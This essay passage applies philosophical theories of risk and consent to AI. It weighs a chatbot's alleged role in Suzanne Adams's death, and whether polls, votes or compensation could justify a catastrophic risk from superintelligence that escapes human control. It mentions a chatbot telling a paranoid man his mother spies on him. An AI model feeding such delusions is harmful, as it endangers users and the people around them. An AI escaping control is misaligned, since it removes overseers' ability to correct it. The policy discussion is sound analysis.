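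In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a test of reciprocity, under which people should recover damages if they are harmed by a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. Two careful drivers have no claim against each other, but a farmer has one against a pilot who crashes onto his land. The test identifies what is wrong with the factory, and with smoking beside a nonsmoker. It works less well for the resident who never drives, because she endangers nobody on the road and would have a claim against even the most careful driver. Reciprocity is also not enough to make a risk acceptable, since two neighbors who fire guns into the air every night endanger each other equally for no good reason.

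The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but holds that a fair exchange of risks can override it. He considers a person's exposure acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The resident who never drives comes out $900 ahead, so driving passes this test, while the neighbors who shoot and the factory fail. The test's weak point is that "system" can be read broadly. The factory's owners could say their neighbors gain far more than $1,000 a year from industry as a whole. But the neighbors would keep most of that gain if this factory filtered its fumes, so besides justifying industry in general, the owners need to justify the risk they could have avoided.

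T. M. Scanlon's hazardous waste example concerned people who had a chance to avoid the danger. In 1998 he offered a more general test, under which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. If objections are judged after the harm has happened, this test might still forbid driving, because a pedestrian's objection to being killed outweighs any one driver's objection to taking the bus. Scanlon replied that a low probability of harm reduces the precautions drivers have to take, but does not weaken the pedestrian's complaint.

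Johann Frick argued in 2015 that we should instead compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children will die with the second vaccine, yet it seems the better choice for every child. By the same reasoning, the resident who never drives has little reason to reject careful driving, while the factory's neighbors can reject its fumes.

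On Frick's approach, whether a risk is justified depends on what people know. If officials knew which 1,000 children would die, those children could reject the second vaccine, even though the same number would die. This gives a company an awkward incentive not to find out whom it is endangering. A risk that is acceptable when spread across an anonymous public may also become unacceptable once the company has evidence about a particular user.

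Chatbots as a whole may be more like cars than like the factory. Many people who never use one could benefit from what others do with it, and very few users attack anyone. If so, a company does not need every stranger's permission to offer a chatbot. But permission to drive does not cover driving drunk, and the benefits of chatbots do not depend on telling a paranoid man that his mother is spying on him. If OpenAI could reasonably have prevented such answers, the general usefulness of ChatGPT does not justify the risk to Suzanne Adams.

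## Can anyone's consent justify a catastrophic risk from AI?

Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that she died because of one man's conversations with a chatbot. Many researchers fear that more capable AI could endanger everybody at once, whether or not they use it. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task and that people might be unable to control. Here, a catastrophic AI risk means a chance that AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control of the future from humans.

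Lawmakers may set a much lower threshold. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

### Nobody knows the odds

In a large survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within 30 years. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had by then put the chance below 0.01 percent. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance that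 things would go "really, really badly". The same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current methods.

These people disagreed partly because they were not all estimating the same outcome, but the researchers' answers were also inconsistent. When another group in the survey estimated the risk of extinction caused by losing control of AI, the median was higher, at 10 percent, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Smokers made a similar mistake when they rated their risk of cancer below their risk of lung cancer.

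In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the right choices can make the risks of building AI "very small", and rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If Amodei is right that the risk depends on precautions, people could not judge what they were accepting without knowing which precautions the companies will take.

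A person can knowingly accept a danger of unknown size, as a test pilot does, but the pilot knows that the size is unknown and can refuse to fly. An AI company could hardly argue that the public understood the risk of an AI catastrophe when well-informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### A 1 percent chance for eight billion people

Suppose that an AI system has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, which means 80 million expected deaths. Suppose too that the world holds a vote and 60 percent of adults accept the chance. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, which gives these results:

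| Group | People | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who accept | 3.36 billion | 33.6 million |
| Adults who refuse | 2.24 billion | 22.4 million |
| Children | 2.40 billion | 24.0 million |
| Everyone | 8.00 billion | 80.0 million |

The proposal wins easily, but 58 percent of the people who would bear the risk have not accepted it. The expected figure also does not show that there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that everyone does.

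The adults who voted yes might meet the capacity and bearing conditions for themselves, but they can't meet either for anyone else. A parent may accept some risks for a child, but usually for the child's own benefit, and a healthy ten-year-old doesn't need a rescue that might kill her. Existing users' consent covers even less than the imaginary vote. A man who signs up for a chatbot to write his emails accepts, at most, the risks of using it, so his consent doesn't meet the scope condition if the company later uses his subscription fees to build a far more dangerous system.

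Consent to a catastrophic risk from AI also can't be a free choice, because nobody can leave the planet to avoid it. People who live near a factory can at least move away, though at some expense. Even people inside the AI industry have little power to decline the risk. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that AI might advance beyond human ability to understand or control it, and that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone.

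Future people can't consent. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong the people it prevents from existing. The problem is clearer if the catastrophe leaves survivors, because their descendants would have to live under whatever system had taken control.

### What "public buy-in" would mean

Since individual consent cannot be obtained, some campaigners have asked for collective consent instead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the public gives its "strong" support. The institute complained in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies were going ahead without "broad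 public consent". By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

The first requirement addresses the knowledge condition, since people could rely on a scientific consensus as patients rely on their doctors. The second is vaguer because the text does not specify how much support counts as strong, which countries have to give it, or who would measure it.

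Polls are the obvious way to measure consent. The institute's poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), reports the answers of 2,000 American adults. They first read a description of "Superhuman AI", including that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The pollsters classed 64 percent as "not bought in". Of all respondents, 30 percent thought companies should never develop it, and the rest of the "not bought in" group thought companies should do so only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent were "bought in", meaning they wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

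The Future of Life Institute publicized a more dramatic figure, that only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development (quoted in a discussion under plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*). That figure probably leaves out people who were content with normal business processes. Respondents also endorsed incompatible policies. According to the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an "immediate pause". Regulating AI like ordinary software was also popular. People rated each policy separately, so these answers show a general wish for caution rather than a choice of policy.

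Polls from 2026 with other wording point the same way:

- In September, 30 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.
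- Asked only about speed, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported in October.
- In February, 63 percent had told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

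None of these questions asked people whether they would accept a specific probability of death. All of the respondents were American, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. Even overwhelming support in such a poll would therefore be poor evidence of consent. But these polls are good evidence against any company that claims the public has already agreed, since most respondents want it to slow down or stop.

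### Votes, laws and payment

Elections provide a better justification than polls for binding people who disagree. Democracies tax people who voted against the taxes, and some have conscripted young men and sent them to die in wars those men opposed. If a majority can do that, it may also seem entitled to accept a 1 percent chance of disaster for everyone.

The comparison with conscription is weaker than it seems. A government that drafts its own citizens answers to them at the next election, and voters have ended unpopular wars. Nobody could vote out a government after an extinction, and the people of Kenya or Peru have no vote in American elections. American voters have hardly decided the question either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27 percent thought it likely that AI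 would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Congress has passed little on the subject. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though Democrats have promised to take it up when they gain control of both chambers in January.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for such a law:

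- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a leading model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement.
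- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself.

The power to block a model would give elected governments a real veto, which the public now lacks. Amodei also concedes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But under his plan a company could go ahead unless officials found the risk unacceptable, whereas the Statement's signatories would make it wait until the public had agreed. Lifland wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate internationally. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology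 first. That is a serious reason against one country pausing alone, but it does not show that citizens anywhere have accepted the danger.

Compensation is the remaining substitute. Since an extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, the money would have to come in advance. At $10 million per death, a 1 percent chance of dying costs each person $100,000, so the bill for 8 billion people would be

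8 billion × $100,000 = $800 trillion

That is about seven times what the world produces in a year. Agencies in poorer countries use much lower values, but even a tenth of the sum would be far more than any company could pay. A better answer from AI's defenders is that the technology itself would compensate people with longer and richer lives.

### Delay costs lives too

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace but also mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would bring such cures sooner, a slowdown would also lead to deaths among people who had not consented to it.

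The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned early about superintelligence, makes the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

His simplest model looks only at people now alive. They have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. With a chance x that it kills everybody at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

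(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 percent

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life. The launch then improves people's expected lives if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

The 97 percent comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. For the same 20 extra years, a child with 70 years ahead of her should accept at most a 22 percent risk, while an 80-year-old with nine years left could accept 69 percent. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict in this way, and says that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch.

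He also acknowledges that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although the simple model values that gamble the same as declining it. His later models account for this caution and for safety research that lowers the risk over time. In many of them, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He adds that the results do not by themselves imply any policy.

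On a cruder calculation, if superintelligence ended all deaths immediately, 62 million people, or 0.8 percent of humanity, would die during a year's delay. Delay would therefore save lives on balance only if each year reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. By this measure, a year of safety work would justify waiting if it were expected to reduce the risk from 10 percent to 8, but not from 1 percent to 0.9. The calculation overstates the deaths caused by delay, since new treatments need trials and take years to reach everyone.

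### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about income. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly chance δ of extinction. A planner chooses how long to use it before stopping for good. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes c. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

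v(c) < g ÷ δ

Jones takes 6 as the starting value of v(c) for the United States. With growth (g) of 10 percent and a yearly risk (δ) of 1 percent, g ÷ δ is 10, which is greater than 6, so the planner starts. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises until the planner stops.

How long the planner continues depends on how quickly people tire of extra income. In the first case below, each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. In the second, satisfaction approaches a ceiling (economists would say that relative risk aversion is 2):

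| Yearly risk of extinction | Each doubling adds the same | Satisfaction approaches a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% chance of extinction | 11 years, 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 2% | Never start | Never start |

In the 40-year case, consumption rises about 55-fold and humanity has a one in three chance of dying out. The planner never starts using AI if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 percent (10 ÷ 6). Small changes in assumptions that nobody can check therefore change the answer from using AI for decades to never using it. Bostrom notes, in summarizing Jones's work, that the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also prevents deaths, because AI then saves lives as well as endangering them.

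The model's danger level is also fixed, an assumption Amodei rejects. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* extends the model to allow for safety progress during a pause. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the corrected results favored pausing in some cases where the original results had not.

### Good for people, or agreed to by them?

Bostrom compares the gamble on AI to surgery, but his analogy leaves out consent. Even if his calculations are right and the gamble would lengthen the life of everyone now alive, a surgeon whose patient had equally good prospects would still have to ask before operating. Taking the gamble would be like operating on 8 billion patients, including those who had said no.

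The mathematician Olle Häggström is one such patient. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose prospects the argument is supposed to improve. A critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised concerns that a count of life-years omits, saying that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A defender of the paper agreed that people care about such things but pointed out that concern for aging parents is a reason to hurry.

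Defenders of the gamble could appeal to hypothetical consent, the claim that people would agree if asked under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, because they cannot ask him and he may die while they wait. Adults can be asked about AI, and most of those polled have been cautious. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". It can show that a bargain is fair, but it does not bind a person who never made it.

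Hypothetical consent is more useful for young children, who cannot give actual consent. But a guardian who approves dangerous surgery usually does it because the child is seriously ill. Most children are not, and their guardians could reasonably prefer to wait, because the operation will probably be safer in ten years, when the children will still be young.

The gamble might still be justified without anyone's consent, as careful driving is. On Johann Frick's view, it would be enough if the risk improved each person's prospects, judged before the outcome is known. Bostrom's argument is best used to show that the gamble meets this condition, but the condition is demanding. The gamble would have to be good for the healthy child as well as the dying man, and better than building the same technology more slowly with more precautions.

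Someone would also have to make that judgment, and a company that expects to earn billions from the launch is a poor choice. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A public body that published its reasoning and could refuse permission would have more authority, but its approval would still expose people who disagreed to a danger they had rejected.

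People who die waiting for a cure also have a complaint, so neither developing AI quickly nor delaying it has everyone's consent. Delay, however, leaves most people alive to reconsider. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a permanent ban or shift the work to less careful developers, and these are good reasons to design a pause carefully. An 80-year-old with a failing heart may sincerely prefer a 10 percent chance of extinction to a ten-year wait. She can accept that risk only for herself, and no company can offer it to her without also imposing it on her grandchildren.
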